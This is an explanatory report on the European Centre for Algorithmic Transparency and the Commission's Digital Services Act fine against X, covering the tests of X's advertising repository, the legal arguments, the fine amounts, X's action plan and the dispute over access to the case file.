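# The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in the Digital Services Act Case against X

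## ECAT, the Digital Services Act and the course of the case

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a unit of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU). It gives the Commission scientific and technical help in enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, which sets the duties of online intermediaries. The law places extra duties on very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. X, formerly Twitter, is one of them. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers. It was the first fine under the DSA. The fullest public record of the case is the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), document C(2025) 8630, which is divided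 into numbered paragraphs called recitals.

### ECAT's place in the Commission

ECAT opened in Seville on 18 April 2023, according to LifeWatch ERIC's *The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency inaugurated in Seville*. It belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. It works from three of that service's sites, which a vacancy notice, EU Bubble Jobs' *Joint Research Centre is hiring a Scientific Project Officer*, lists as Seville, Ispra in Italy, and Brussels. ECAT's size is less certain. Before the opening, the news site Innovation Origins reported a planned team of 30, with ten people already hired, but the Commission's yearly accounts of DSA enforcement list the cost of ECAT's support and no headcount.

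The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) lists €7 million for 2024 under an agreement between ECAT and DG CNECT, the Commission department that runs DSA investigations. The money paid for "technical and scientific support in investigations and enforcement policies". The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists €1 million for the same service in 2025. Neither report explains the drop. Over the same period, the Commission's DSA supervision staff grew from about 81 full-time equivalents to about 138, and the recruits included data scientists, so DG CNECT may have done more of the technical work itself. The drop could also reflect a change in the timing of payments.

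The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *About ECAT* page says that the centre inspects algorithmic systems, runs technical tests of how they work, and advises on procedures for giving regulators and researchers access to data. ECAT also does longer-term research on the social effects of such systems. It is not a regulator and cannot open a case or impose a fine. Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024), the second of whom heads the unit, write that it contributes expertise to supervision and enforcement, which are exclusively the Commission's role. DG CNECT runs the cases, and the Commission takes the decisions.

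Around the time ECAT opened, Commission officials said it would identify "smoking guns" for DSA cases, according to Fudzilla's *EU opens research unit to monitor big tech*. ECAT has been more reserved about X. In its August 2024 newsletter, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (2024) wrote that its team had spent the summer "contributing to case investigations". It also reported the Commission's provisional findings against X, but did not claim a part in them. The dates in the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* suggest that the Commission had by then opened proceedings against only X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. X was therefore quite likely among the cases ECAT meant, but the newsletter does not confirm this or specify what the work involved.

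### The duties at issue

The fine is based on three articles of the DSA. Article 25(1) bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 39 requires very large platforms that show ads to keep a public archive of them, called the advertising repository. Anyone must be able to search it by several criteria at once and query it through an application programming interface (API), which lets software request data directly. Article 40(12) requires very large platforms to give researchers who meet conditions such as independence from commercial interests prompt access to publicly accessible data for research into systemic risks.

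Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks. According to EU Law Analysis (2025), these include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on human rights, elections, public security, gender-based violence, the protection of minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission has pursued X under these articles from the start but has not yet reached a decision on them.

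### From designation to decision

The Commission designated X on 25 April 2023, and the company's extra duties began on 28 August. X's first risk assessment report was due that day but arrived on 14 September. On 5 September, the Commission had written to X with questions about its effect on elections and civic discourse. The Commission sent its first formal request for information on 12 October, five days after the Hamas attack on Israel. The request dealt in part with illegal content related to the attack, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*.

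On 18 December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, its first under the DSA, and divided them into four files. DSA.100101 concerns deceptive design, DSA.100102 researchers' access to data, and DSA.100103 the advertising repository. DSA.100100 covers the rest of the case, which includes how X assesses and mitigates systemic risks and, judging by the articles the Commission attached to its later questions, how X handles users' notices about illegal content.

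The three narrower files moved quickly at first. On 12 July 2024, less than seven months after the proceedings opened, the Commission adopted preliminary findings in them. Preliminary findings formally set out suspected breaches, and a company may answer them before any decision. On the same day, the Commission extended all four files to Elon Musk, who had bought the platform in October 2022, and to every company he controls. X had until 9 August to respond, but received two extensions and replied on 26 September. Musk, who was also an addressee, sent no observations. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had given its views at a meeting on 9 August.

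More than fourteen months later, on 25 February 2025, X asked for "prompt feedback or guidance" on its arguments. The Commission answered two days later that the investigation was still going on. It issued its decision on 5 December 2025, holding four parties liable together under the name "the provider of X": X Internet Unlimited Company, X Holdings Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp. and Musk.

### How technical evidence enters a case

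Under Article 67 of the DSA, the European Commission can send a company a request for information, a formal set of written questions, either as a simple request or by decision. The company risks a fine if it supplies incorrect or misleading information in response to either type. If the request is made by decision, the company also risks a fine or periodic penalties for failing to answer. The Commission lists six requests in its account of the procedure against X, all simple.

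| Date | Files | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 October 2023 | None open yet | Ten articles of the DSA, including 34, 35, 39 and 40(12) but not 25 |
| 22 December 2023 | All four | Every provision named in the opening decision |
| 14 March 2024 | DSA.100100 | Risks from the spread of content made with generative AI |
| 8 May 2024 | DSA.100100, DSA.100102, DSA.100103 | Notices of illegal content, systemic risks, the advertising repository, researchers' access |
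| 18 June 2024 | All four | X's corporate structure |
| 2 June 2025 | None named | Changes to that structure |

X's answers are its own account of its systems, so the Commission needs ways to check them. In recital 10 it names further sources: interviews under Article 68, other requests for information, and "its own testing of the relevant systems of X's online interface". The documents that X's lawyers later asked to see give some idea of what the Commission gathered. They included notes of interviews with researchers, papers from a national authority and outputs from X's advertising repository.

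Recital 10 does not specify who did the testing. ECAT or DG CNECT's own data scientists may have done it, but the Commission also contracts out such work. Its 2024 accounts include ten service contracts, worth €13.91 million, on subjects such as compliance monitoring and "market intelligence and evidence gathering", and a much smaller group of studies that covered compliance with Article 39, the advertising provision. ECAT's August 2024 newsletter carried a call for tenders from firms willing to support DSA case teams with evidence. A test attributed to "the Commission" was therefore not necessarily done by ECAT.

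For five working days in August 2024, DG CNECT opened a data room on its premises where X's outside advisers could read the file under conditions of confidentiality. The advisers X listed included technical experts as well as lawyers and economists.

Testing from outside has limits, and for these the DSA gives the Commission a stronger tool: it can order a very large platform to keep documents and to provide access to its databases and algorithms, with explanations. The measures of 17 January 2025 show how such powers work in practice. They concerned X's recommender system, the software that selects and ranks the posts each user sees. As CDE Almería's *Commission directs additional investigative measures to X in ongoing Digital Services Act* describes them, there were three:

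- X had to hand over internal documentation on the system, and on any recent changes to it, by 15 February 2025.
- X had to retain internal documents about future changes to the design and operation of its algorithms from 17 January to 31 December 2025, unless the investigation ended sooner.
- The Commission asked for access to certain of X's commercial APIs, so that it could research content moderation and the virality of accounts directly.

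The Commission demanded the documents through a request by decision, the binding form that it never used against X in the three files that led to the fine. The recommender system called for more because an outside observer can see which posts rise in a feed but can only guess at the rule that raised them, and that rule may change in the meantime. Internal documents can show the rule, a retention order preserves the record of later changes, and API access allows measurement on a larger scale than a handful of test accounts. EU Reporter's *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X in the ongoing proceedings* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, on steps "to shed light on the compliance of X's recommender systems".

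### The undecided file, DSA.100100

The chronology in the decision that fined X omits the January 2025 measures, going from September 2024 to February 2025. This fits the division of the files. The recommender system is a matter of systemic risk, which falls under DSA.100100, the file the Commission left open when it closed the other three. According to the Commission's description in Datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7*, notices of illegal content and X's measures against such content, including terrorist material, also remain under investigation.

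On 26 January 2026 the Commission extended its open 2023 investigation of X's recommender system and opened a new one into Grok, the AI chatbot from Musk's company xAI that is built into X. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports that the extension covers all systemic risks arising from the recommender system, including the effect of X's announced switch to a recommender based on Grok. The new investigation concerns whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The main example of these risks is manipulated sexually explicit images, some of which may amount to child sexual abuse material. The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a special risk assessment before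 deploying those functions, as the DSA requires when new features have a critical impact on a platform's risks.

The Commission had already asked X about generative AI under DSA.100100 in March 2024, and it sent a request specifically about Grok in September 2025. Yet X has filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok or assessing it as a risk, as Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's own service or a related system, and wants the Commission to use the case to stop platforms from leaving integrated services out of their assessments.

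By 6 November 2026, when the European Commission last updated its list of enforcement actions, it had announced no preliminary findings against X on systemic risks or on Grok. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the Grok investigation as undecided. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu nineteen months after opening proceedings, while the systemic-risk investigation of X has been open for almost three years. This is probably partly because systemic-risk cases require a different kind of proof. From outside, an investigator can examine a checkmark, a search tool or the form that researchers fill in to request data. To show that a platform failed to assess a risk diligently, the Commission has to establish what the algorithm does to a large population of users and what the company should have known about it. The investigation also grew in 2026, which will have added to the work.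 Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back DSA enforcement, which may also have slowed the Commission, though the dates alone are not proof of this.

The Commission can still send more requests, hold interviews and carry out inspections. It may also impose interim measures if X makes no meaningful changes to its service, according to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026).

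This work matches ECAT's stated focus on recommender systems better than anything else in the case, but any part ECAT has in it is undocumented. The closest thing to evidence is an interview in ECAT's August 2024 newsletter, in which a new team member, Astrid Bertrand, mentions working on generative AI and recommender systems without naming a platform. The partner on record as having worked closely with the Commission to prepare the January 2026 investigation is the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

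## ECAT's tests of X's advertising repository

The European Commission credits ECAT by name under two figures in the decision, both about the advertising repository. Figure 5 shows a report that ECAT downloaded from the repository on 19 June 2024. Figure 9 shows an error message that ECAT received from the repository's API on 26 April 2024.

Figure 5 is more useful for working out who ran the tests. Its source line cites document 219 in file DSA.100103, and document 219-1 is the Technical Analysis, which records the Commission's tests of the repository. ECAT therefore supplied at least one exhibit in that entry and probably wrote the whole analysis, though the Commission does not say so. The Commission credits two other figures from the same entry only to X's website, and the decision's text attributes the tests only to "the Commission", which need not mean ECAT. Outsiders cannot easily check,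 because the Commission has not published the records behind its DSA investigations, as Fabbri (2026) points out in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. They know the tests only from the decision's recitals and footnotes.

### What a user could search for

Article 39(2) requires the repository to include each advertisement's content, the person on whose behalf it ran, the person who paid for it, the dates it ran, its targeting and the number of people it reached. The platform has to keep this information available until a year after the ad last appeared.

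The testers found that X's search tool required users to fill in all three of its fields: one advertiser's X account, one member state and a range of dates. Users could not search the whole EU at once, or search by an ad's content, its payer or the groups it targeted. The results came as a .csv file, a plain table that users had to open in other software such as Excel because the page did not display them.

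A user therefore has to know who is advertising for the tool to be useful. A journalist can look up what a particular car maker has advertised in Germany, but one looking for unknown scam accounts has no name to enter. A representative of CheckFirst, a research company that had compared the large platforms' repositories, made the same point to the Commission in an interview in May 2024. The interview also covered a disinformation campaign, probably Russian, that the research group AI Forensics had detected in ads on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European elections. The representative said that equivalent research on X would require search functions that X did not offer.

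X replied that three criteria already make a search "multicriteria". It argued that Article 39(1) governs how the tool works, that Article 39(2) governs what information it contains, and that neither requires a search field for every item listed in Article 39(2). The Commission answered that Article 39(1) refers directly to Article 39(2), and that the repository is meant to let the public and regulators discover risks they do not yet know about. The Commission's reading seems better, because X's reading would let a platform comply with a tool that is useless for the discovery the law is meant to allow. X does have a point about the wording, since the legislators never listed the search criteria.

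The Commission withdrew one criticism from its preliminary findings, that X left commercial communications (posts that users themselves declare to be advertising) out of the search. In its decision, it accepted that these posts do not belong in a multicriteria search, although X still has to publish them.

X also claimed that all the other very large platforms had interpreted Article 39 similarly. Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* (2024), a comparison of 11 companies' repositories carried out with CheckFirst, only partly supports this. Google's web repository also lacked keyword search, but TikTok's had it and let users combine it with other criteria. The testers considered none of the repositories fully functional, but named X's and AliExpress's as the worst.

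The Commission answered that one company's breach does not excuse another's. It had also opened proceedings over TikTok's and AliExpress's repositories. On the day it fined X, it accepted binding commitments from TikTok to show the complete content of ads and update its repository within 24 hours, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

### The 200-second wait

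One test examined how long X's tool took to produce a report. After a user requests a report, the browser checks every two seconds whether it is ready. The report always arrived after exactly 100 checks, or three minutes and twenty seconds. When the testers made the browser send the 100 checks in quick succession, the same report arrived within seconds. The European Commission later put the accelerated time at 15 seconds and said it could be shorter. The method also worked for large advertisers with several hundred ads.

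The number of checks determined the wait. If X's servers had needed 200 seconds to gather the data, sending the checks faster would not have shortened it.

X had confirmed the figure in reply to a request for information. It wrote that each report should take 3.334 minutes "based on the design" of the repository, regardless of the number of ads, the country or the period. Yet X showed users who were waiting for a report a notice that the time depended on their search and filter selections.

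Each report covers only one advertiser in one country, so looking up a single advertiser in all 27 member states takes 90 minutes. Looking up 100 advertisers takes 150 hours if the user requests one report at a time. At 15 seconds a report, the same work would take a little over 11 hours.

The Commission's outside experts had also noticed the delay. A representative of Ravineo, a company that works on advertising transparency, thought it had to be deliberate because it was the same regardless of a report's size. A researcher at the Institut des Systèmes Complexes de Paris Île-de-France (ISC-PIF) considered it excessive for reports that turned out to be empty. Mozilla and CheckFirst recorded a longer wait, of five to ten minutes, in tests between December 2023 and January 2024, but did not establish the cause.

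X denied slowing the tool on purpose. It said that it had gradually reduced the response time as far as its technical architecture allowed, and that a redesign would be costly and might introduce errors. The Commission replied that its accelerated reports had contained no errors, and that X had described the download system as working in 100 percent of cases, including during the period of those tests. It added that a company must build an architecture that allows it to comply, regardless of the limits of the one it has chosen.

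The test is strong evidence against X's claim that it had already reached the technical minimum for response times, but weaker evidence that X intended the delay. Developers sometimes limit how fast a tool responds to protect their servers, and the released text of the decision redacts part of X's technical explanation. The Commission still concluded that the delay was intentional. The breach does not depend on that conclusion, since a tool can be too slow to serve its purpose even if nobody intended the delay. X has since promised faster responses, in a plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), which is hard to reconcile with its claim about the technical minimum.

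The Commission probably went too far when it wrote that the delay made the tool "de facto unusable in practice". *How 𝕏 Lets Brands Target Your Sensitive Data* (2025), a report by Paul Bouchaud of the French National Centre for Scientific Research, found that TotalEnergies had excluded users interested in Green politicians and environmental activists from its ad targeting. The report relies entirely on information that X disclosed through the repository in May and June 2025. But it studied known advertisers, which is the kind of research the tool allows. When Bouchaud extended the report a month later, the additional accounts came from crowdsourcing.

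### Missing advertisements

An earlier study by Bouchaud gave the Commission its best evidence that the repository was incomplete. Bouchaud had a record of 31,362 ads that X showed to 151 users in France between 1 September 2023 and 18 April 2024. The study is dated 8 May 2024, so all of those ads should still have been in the repository. Bouchaud could not look up every ad because of the tool's limits, so the study used one sample covering 20 of the 200 largest advertisers and another drawn at random from the whole record.

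The results, as the European Commission reports them, look very different from those of Mozilla and CheckFirst:

| Test | What the testers looked for | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mozilla and CheckFirst | Ads seen on X the day before | 100% |
| Bouchaud, large advertisers | 11,045 ads | 5,768 ads (52.2%) |
| Bouchaud, random sample | 250 ads from 165 advertisers | 58% |
| Commission | One advertiser's ads in Germany, same period, on two dates | Over 260 ads on 7 May 2024, none on 13 June |

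The most likely explanation is the age of the ads. Mozilla and CheckFirst looked for each ad 24 hours after they had seen it, when few advertisers would have deleted anything. Bouchaud looked for ads up to eight months old, and attributed the gaps largely to accounts that had since been suspended or deleted. The Commission's test also supports this explanation. An account called HeroWarsWeb had more than 260 ads in the first report and none in the second, although at least some of them were less than a year old.

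Users of the repository cannot see such a gap. X tells them in its instructions, *Ads transparency*, that a blank file "may indicate no ads were served by that advertiser". Anyone who first looked up HeroWarsWeb in Germany on 13 June would have had good reason to believe that it had not advertised there.

X objected that Bouchaud's sample was very limited and covered only France, and that the Commission had ignored the favourable result from Mozilla and CheckFirst. The sample's size is not a serious problem, because 250 random ads give a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way, which still leaves a large share missing. The figure from the larger sample may even favour X, because Bouchaud excluded one advertiser whose ads were all missing. Including them would lower the share found from 52% to about 47%. A better reason for doubt is that the 151 users may not have seen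 a typical selection of ads, even for France. The Commission can reasonably say that X's archive had large gaps, but not that half of all ads in the EU were missing.

Sources also disagree about how many ads were tested to reach the favourable result. Mozilla and CheckFirst describe a test of 100 ads on each platform, but the Commission says in a footnote that they checked ten ads shown to one user. Even if the larger number is right, a test after one day cannot show whether X kept ads for a year.

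X argued that the law does not require it to keep the content of ads that advertisers have deleted. This is its weakest argument about the repository, because the one-year rule explicitly covers ads that are no longer running. Without that rule, a dishonest advertiser could escape scrutiny by deleting the post.

The repository did not include the content of the ads it listed. X's reports instead linked to the original posts, which advertisers could delete or alter, and X's terms barred users from collecting the posts automatically. X said that storing the content would take a disproportionate amount of computing resources. The Commission replied that X already stored it to show the ads.

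The payer's name could also be missing. If someone had paid by credit card, a user had to request the name from X through a separate form. X defended this on privacy grounds. The Commission answered that Article 39 provides the legal basis for publishing the name, and that the President of the EU's General Court had rejected a similar privacy argument in a case brought by Aylo Freesites, another platform company.

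### The bulk file and the October outage

X published nothing on commercial communications until at least 25 October 2023, almost two months after its duties began. In November it added a separate file for them. The testers found that this file was 13 gigabytes and had at least 161 million entries, but that each entry appeared at least 57 times. Without the repeats, it would have had about 2.8 million. Excel can display only about a million rows on a sheet, so even a clean file would have been awkward for an ordinary user, though much easier for a researcher with basic programming skills.

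X said the file was easily accessible and fully searchable, and that the Commission had never complained about its size. The Commission replied that X's duties did not depend on a warning, and that X would have noticed the problem at once if it had tried to open the file. Mozilla and CheckFirst seem to have missed the file, since their report counted X among the platforms that published no such content.

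The search tool also broke down for at least ten days in October 2023. WhoTargetsMe, a non-profit organisation that studies online advertising, publicly reported the fault on 17 October, and CheckFirst wrote to X about it two days later. The Commission's testers traced the fault to a typing error in the download link and confirmed that it lasted until at least 27 October. Ravineo and CheckFirst reported further problems in December and January. X called these isolated incidents, which is a fair description of the typing error but not of the duplicated file, the missing ads or the API.

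### The API

X instructs researchers to access the API by opening a developer account, creating an app, obtaining an access token and requesting a report. When the testers followed these steps, they received error 453, with a message that they might need a different access level and a link to X's paid subscriptions. They got the same error with an account that cost USD 100 a month. The API used the same technical infrastructure as the public search tool, so X was in effect directing users to a paid service for data that was free on its website.

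In a footnote, the European Commission gives six dates for its trials: 12 April and 12 May 2023, and 27 January, 21 February, 25 March and 14 June 2024. The two 2023 dates are odd because X's duty to provide an API began only on 28 August 2023, and the first date also precedes ECAT's opening on 18 April 2023. Someone may have swapped the day and the month. The trials would then have taken place on 4 and 5 December 2023, two weeks before the Commission opened proceedings, which would make much more sense. None of the six dates matches that of ECAT's screenshot in Figure 9, 26 April 2024, so either the footnote leaves out a trial or one of the dates is wrong.

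These errors matter less because the Commission's trials were not the only evidence. CheckFirst told X on 8 November 2023 that the API did not work, and had received no answer by May 2024. The researcher at ISC-PIF emailed X about the same error on 27 April 2024 and received no reply. Ravineo bought a USD 100 subscription but did not gain access.

The strongest confirmation came from X's own auditors, who reported an error when they tested the API "despite owning all account tiers". Their result helps fill a gap in the Commission's evidence, as its testers had been unable to verify whether the USD 5,000 subscription would have worked.

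X insisted that the API was free for everyone. It blamed a bug, which it said it fixed as soon as it identified the cause, on 13 July 2024, the day after the Commission adopted its preliminary findings. When the Commission tried the API again on 6 February 2025, it was still malfunctioning. The API may have worked for a time in between, but X had not fixed it permanently. X's claim that nobody had repeatedly alerted it is even harder to accept, given the messages from researchers and the Commission's opening decision of December 2023, which explicitly mentioned the API.

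### X's objections to the case as a whole

X complained that the Commission had never issued guidelines on how to build a repository. Article 39(3) allows the Commission to issue them but does not require it to, and the Commission argued that it could not wait for guidelines before enforcing the law. Mozilla and CheckFirst also wanted guidelines. X's complaint has some force where the law is vague, as with the search criteria, but not where an API returns an error every time, which is clearly a fault even without guidelines.

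X also pointed out that independent auditors had found it compliant with Article 39 in 2024. An audit does not bind the Commission, and this one undermines its own conclusion. The auditors failed to use the API and wrote that the search output was "overly challenging for the average user".

Finally, X accused the Commission of misreading the Mozilla and CheckFirst report and the minutes of the related interview, which X considered the Commission's main evidence. The report was indeed not a legal assessment and expressly left that to the regulator. Mozilla had asked for five changes to the draft minutes so that they would not suggest it had assessed X's compliance. The Commission replied that the changes had not affected the substance and that Mozilla and CheckFirst had approved the final version. It also said that its own trials were the most important part of the evidence. This seems right,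 because the Commission's testers demonstrated the artificial delay, the vanished ads, the duplicated file and the API error themselves, and depended on outside research mainly to estimate how many ads were missing.

Fabbri argues that researchers without access to confidential information could, in principle, have reached most of the same results. This is largely true of the repository tests, because they required little more than a browser, a developer account and some programming. However, outsiders could not have obtained X's written answer that every report was designed to take the same time.

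## The fine, the remedies and the challenges to the decision

The €120 million is the sum of three fines, one for each breach. Under the DSA, the Commission can fine a very large platform that breaks the law intentionally or negligently. Each fine can be up to 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The Commission must also consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach. The European Commission divided the sum as follows:

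| Breach | Nature of the breach | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive checkmarks, Article 25(1) | Particularly serious | €45 million |
| Advertising repository, Article 39 | Serious | €35 million |
| Researchers' access to data, Article 40(12) | Serious | €40 million |

### How the Commission set the amounts

The Commission found that X called paying users verified without reliable checks. This breach drew the largest part of the fine because Article 25(1) is one of the few DSA rules that ban a specific practice outright, and because deceptive design harms users directly. The Commission described the other two articles as procedural. Breaching them harms researchers and supervisors directly, but users only indirectly. In its preliminary findings, the Commission had called all three breaches "particularly serious". X replied that the DSA does not rank its provisions by seriousness. The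 Commission then ranked the three breaches, which favoured X on two of them.

On researchers' access, the Commission objected to X's fees, its ban on collecting public data automatically and the extra conditions it set for applicants. It does not say why this fine is €5 million higher than the one for the repository. The likely reason is that shutting out researchers also makes it harder to supervise how X handles systemic risks, which the Commission said made that breach more serious.

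The Commission's assessment of gravity relied heavily on X's size. X reported 109 million monthly users in the EU in April 2024 and about 95 million a year later, both more than twice the threshold for a very large platform. X objected that this reasoning would make a breach by any very large platform grave. The Commission answered that X is big even among those platforms, and that a larger audience means more people are deceived. It also considered X's possible gains, including subscription revenue and the fees X charged researchers for data that should have been free.

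The breaches had lasted at least 27 months, which the Commission classed as a medium duration and X did not dispute. There were no aggravating circumstances, and the only mitigating one was that the law was new and this was the first decision under it.

X also denied any intent or negligence, saying that the rules were vague, that there was no case law or guidance, and that it had acted in good faith. The Commission replied that companies have to work out what a new law requires of them, and that the platform had almost two decades of experience in giving researchers data. It concluded that X had acted "intentionally or, at the very least, negligently". The fines therefore do not depend on proof of intent, which helps the Commission where that proof is weak, as with the 200-second wait in the advertising repository.

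In the decision, the Commission gives no formula connecting these factors to the amounts, no starting figure and no percentage. Nor does it say how much the law's novelty reduced the fines. It cites EU court rulings that, when there are no guidelines on fines, it only has to state clearly which factors it considered. Listing the factors may satisfy the courts, but it gives other platforms little idea of how much they would be fined for a similar breach.

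The parties also disagreed about whose turnover sets the 6% ceiling. X wanted to count only its Irish subsidiary. The Commission counted the whole economic unit controlled by Musk, because the DSA takes its definition of turnover from EU merger law, which covers whole groups. The Commission asked for that unit's turnover, but X supplied only the 2024 turnover of X Holdings Corp., which the released text redacts. The Commission says the three fines together are below 6% of that figure, so X Holdings must have had a turnover of at least €2 billion. The dispute could therefore affect the amount only if the court counted the Irish subsidiary alone and its turnover was below €750 million, in which case the ceiling would reduce the largest fine.

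### Why Musk and the parent companies are liable

The European Commission imposed each fine jointly on Musk and the three companies that it counts as the provider of X, so it can demand the full sum from any of them. The DSA places its duties on the "provider" of a service but does not define the word. The Commission interpreted it as the whole economic unit behind the service, by analogy with competition law. In competition cases, EU courts presume that a parent company controls a subsidiary it wholly owns, unless the parent can prove otherwise. X Holdings owns all of the Irish company through a chain of subsidiaries, and X.AI Holdings has owned all of X Holdings since 28 March 2025.

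Musk was the majority shareholder of X Holdings but not its only one, and the Commission relied on evidence that he actually controlled it. The Irish company had itself written that "Elon Musk ultimately controls X Holdings Corp." The Commission also cited Musk's posts. In November 2022 he announced that a blue checkmark would cost $8 a month. In February 2023 he defended charging about $100 a month for access to the API, as the platform was ending free access. These posts are good evidence because they connect Musk to decisions about the checkmarks and researchers' access, two of the three subjects of the fine.

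X made three arguments against this:

- The Commission had addressed its 2023 designation of X only to the Irish company, so only that company had the duties of a very large platform.
- A provider is whoever actually runs the service, and the DSA deliberately says "provider" rather than "undertaking", the term in competition law.
- In its *Sumal* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice required a specific link between a company's business and the breach before the company can be liable for it.

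The Commission replied to the first argument that it designates services, not companies. It had no power to investigate X's ownership before the designation, and had expressly left open the possibility that the provider might include more than the Irish company. It replied to the second that the DSA would be ineffective if the DSA bound only a subsidiary that carries out its parent's instructions.

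The *Sumal* argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The preliminary findings treated all of Musk's companies as part of the provider, including the rocket maker SpaceX, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company and the brain-implant company Neuralink, none of which runs a social network. In its final decision, the Commission held liable only Musk and companies in X's own chain of ownership.

X.AI Holdings may have the strongest case of the four. It is liable for the same fines as the other three, even though it became X's ultimate parent 19 months after the breaches began and the Commission had addressed the preliminary findings only to the others.

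### What X has to change

The decision sets up two procedures because the DSA's enhanced supervision covers only the extra duties of very large platforms, while Article 25, on deceptive design, also applies to smaller online platforms. X therefore had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would fix the checkmarks, and 90 to end the breach. The Commission wanted X to stop calling users verified without reliable checks, explain the badge more prominently, stop boosting badge holders' posts in a misleading way, and tell users about the changes.

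X had 90 working days to submit an action plan for the repository and researchers' access, and the plan had to include an independent audit. The European Board for Digital Services then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission another month to decide, according to EU Reporter.

If X misses a deadline or its measures are inadequate, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. If a breach covered by the action plan continues, the Commission can also start a procedure to block access to the service. The threat of daily penalties probably matters more to X than the €120 million fine, because they could exceed it if the delay were long enough.

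### What X has done since

X had tried to deal with the checkmark problem before the decision by showing users in Europe a banner explaining the badge. The banner ran from 18 May to 23 September 2025 and, according to X, received over 90 million unique impressions. The Commission was not persuaded, because each user saw the banner only once and the misleading design stayed in place.

On 13 March 2026 a Commission spokesman said that X had proposed changes to the checkmark, as The News International's *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (2026) reports. X submitted the proposals on time, but neither side published the details, according to heise online's *X concedes on initial EU demands*.

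The fine was due the following Monday. A company that goes to court can either pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. X met the deadline. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed payment, but Sumsub (2026), an identity-verification company, writes that the Commission did not say which option X had chosen. Musk also closed the Commission's advertising account on X. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* points out that this had little practical effect because the Commission had stopped buying ads there two years earlier.

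By July, X had changed the label on its checkmarks from "verified" to "premium", according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). This addresses the Commission's first demand but does not settle whether X still misleadingly boosts accounts with the badge. In *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) write that the badge still looks as it did when it meant Twitter had verified an account, and that X should change how its algorithm treats the badge. The Commission does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether the new label is enough.

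It did accept the action plan for the other two breaches, on 15 July 2026. The table compares the changes the Commission had asked X to consider with its later summary of X's commitments:

| Change the Commission asked for | X's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Search by all the information the repository must contain | Better search features |
| Results that users can read without other software | Not in the summary |
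| Shorter response times | Faster responses |
| Complete and reliable information for the whole period | More information about ads |
| An API without technical or contractual obstacles | Access through an API |
| Expert review of researchers' applications, with no extra conditions on affiliation or location | Improved screening |
| Free and prompt access to the API for researchers | Free access and faster screening |
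| Published data quotas, with quick extensions | Not in the summary |
| No contractual ban on scraping (automated collection of public data) by eligible researchers | New terms without the ban |

The gaps may exist only because the summary is short. But "better search features" could mean anything from one new filter to the full search the Commission demanded, so outsiders cannot easily judge the commitments.

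In its opinion of 15 June, the Board, which represents the national regulators, considered X's proposed changes partially adequate but found the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The European Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must consider when carrying it out. It could do so because the DSA requires it only to take the Board's opinion into account. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission promised to focus its monitoring on the problems the regulators had raised.

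The Board had good reason to worry about the audit, since X had passed its 2024 audit despite the broken API. X has until mid-January 2027, six months after the Commission's approval, to carry out the plan. It must then submit an external audit and follow any recommendations in it. The Commission's statement does not mention a role for ECAT, but repeating the 2024 repository tests would be an easy way to check the auditors' work.

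### The dispute over the data room

X also argued that the Commission had violated its rights of defence, mainly by restricting its access to the evidence. The file had about 3,800 documents. X received direct copies of those cited in the preliminary findings, but only its outside advisers could see the rest, in the five-day data room. They had 45 hours, or about 84 documents an hour for the whole team. They worked on four laptops without an internet connection, two of which crashed. X also complained that the constant presence of officials prevented its lawyers from discussing strategy.

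The European Commission replied that the advisers never asked for more time or a separate room to talk in, though they could have had both. It said that its technicians had arrived within two minutes of each crash, that only five documents contained redactions, and that the advisers had declined an offer to read unredacted printouts. It also argued that its procedure is more generous than the one in competition cases, where even outside advisers cannot see confidential documents.

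X's main problem was that its own staff could not see most of the file, which extra days would not have solved. Many of these documents were not confidential, but the Commission puts every document it has not cited into the data room because this is faster. X cited a competition case, *Bulgarian Energy Holding*, in which the General Court had criticised excessive use of a data room. The Commission was appealing that judgment, and answered that no specific legislation governed the data room in that case, whereas a 2023 implementing regulation provides for one under the DSA. To win on this point, X may therefore have to show that the regulation itself is unfair, not only that the Commission applied it harshly.

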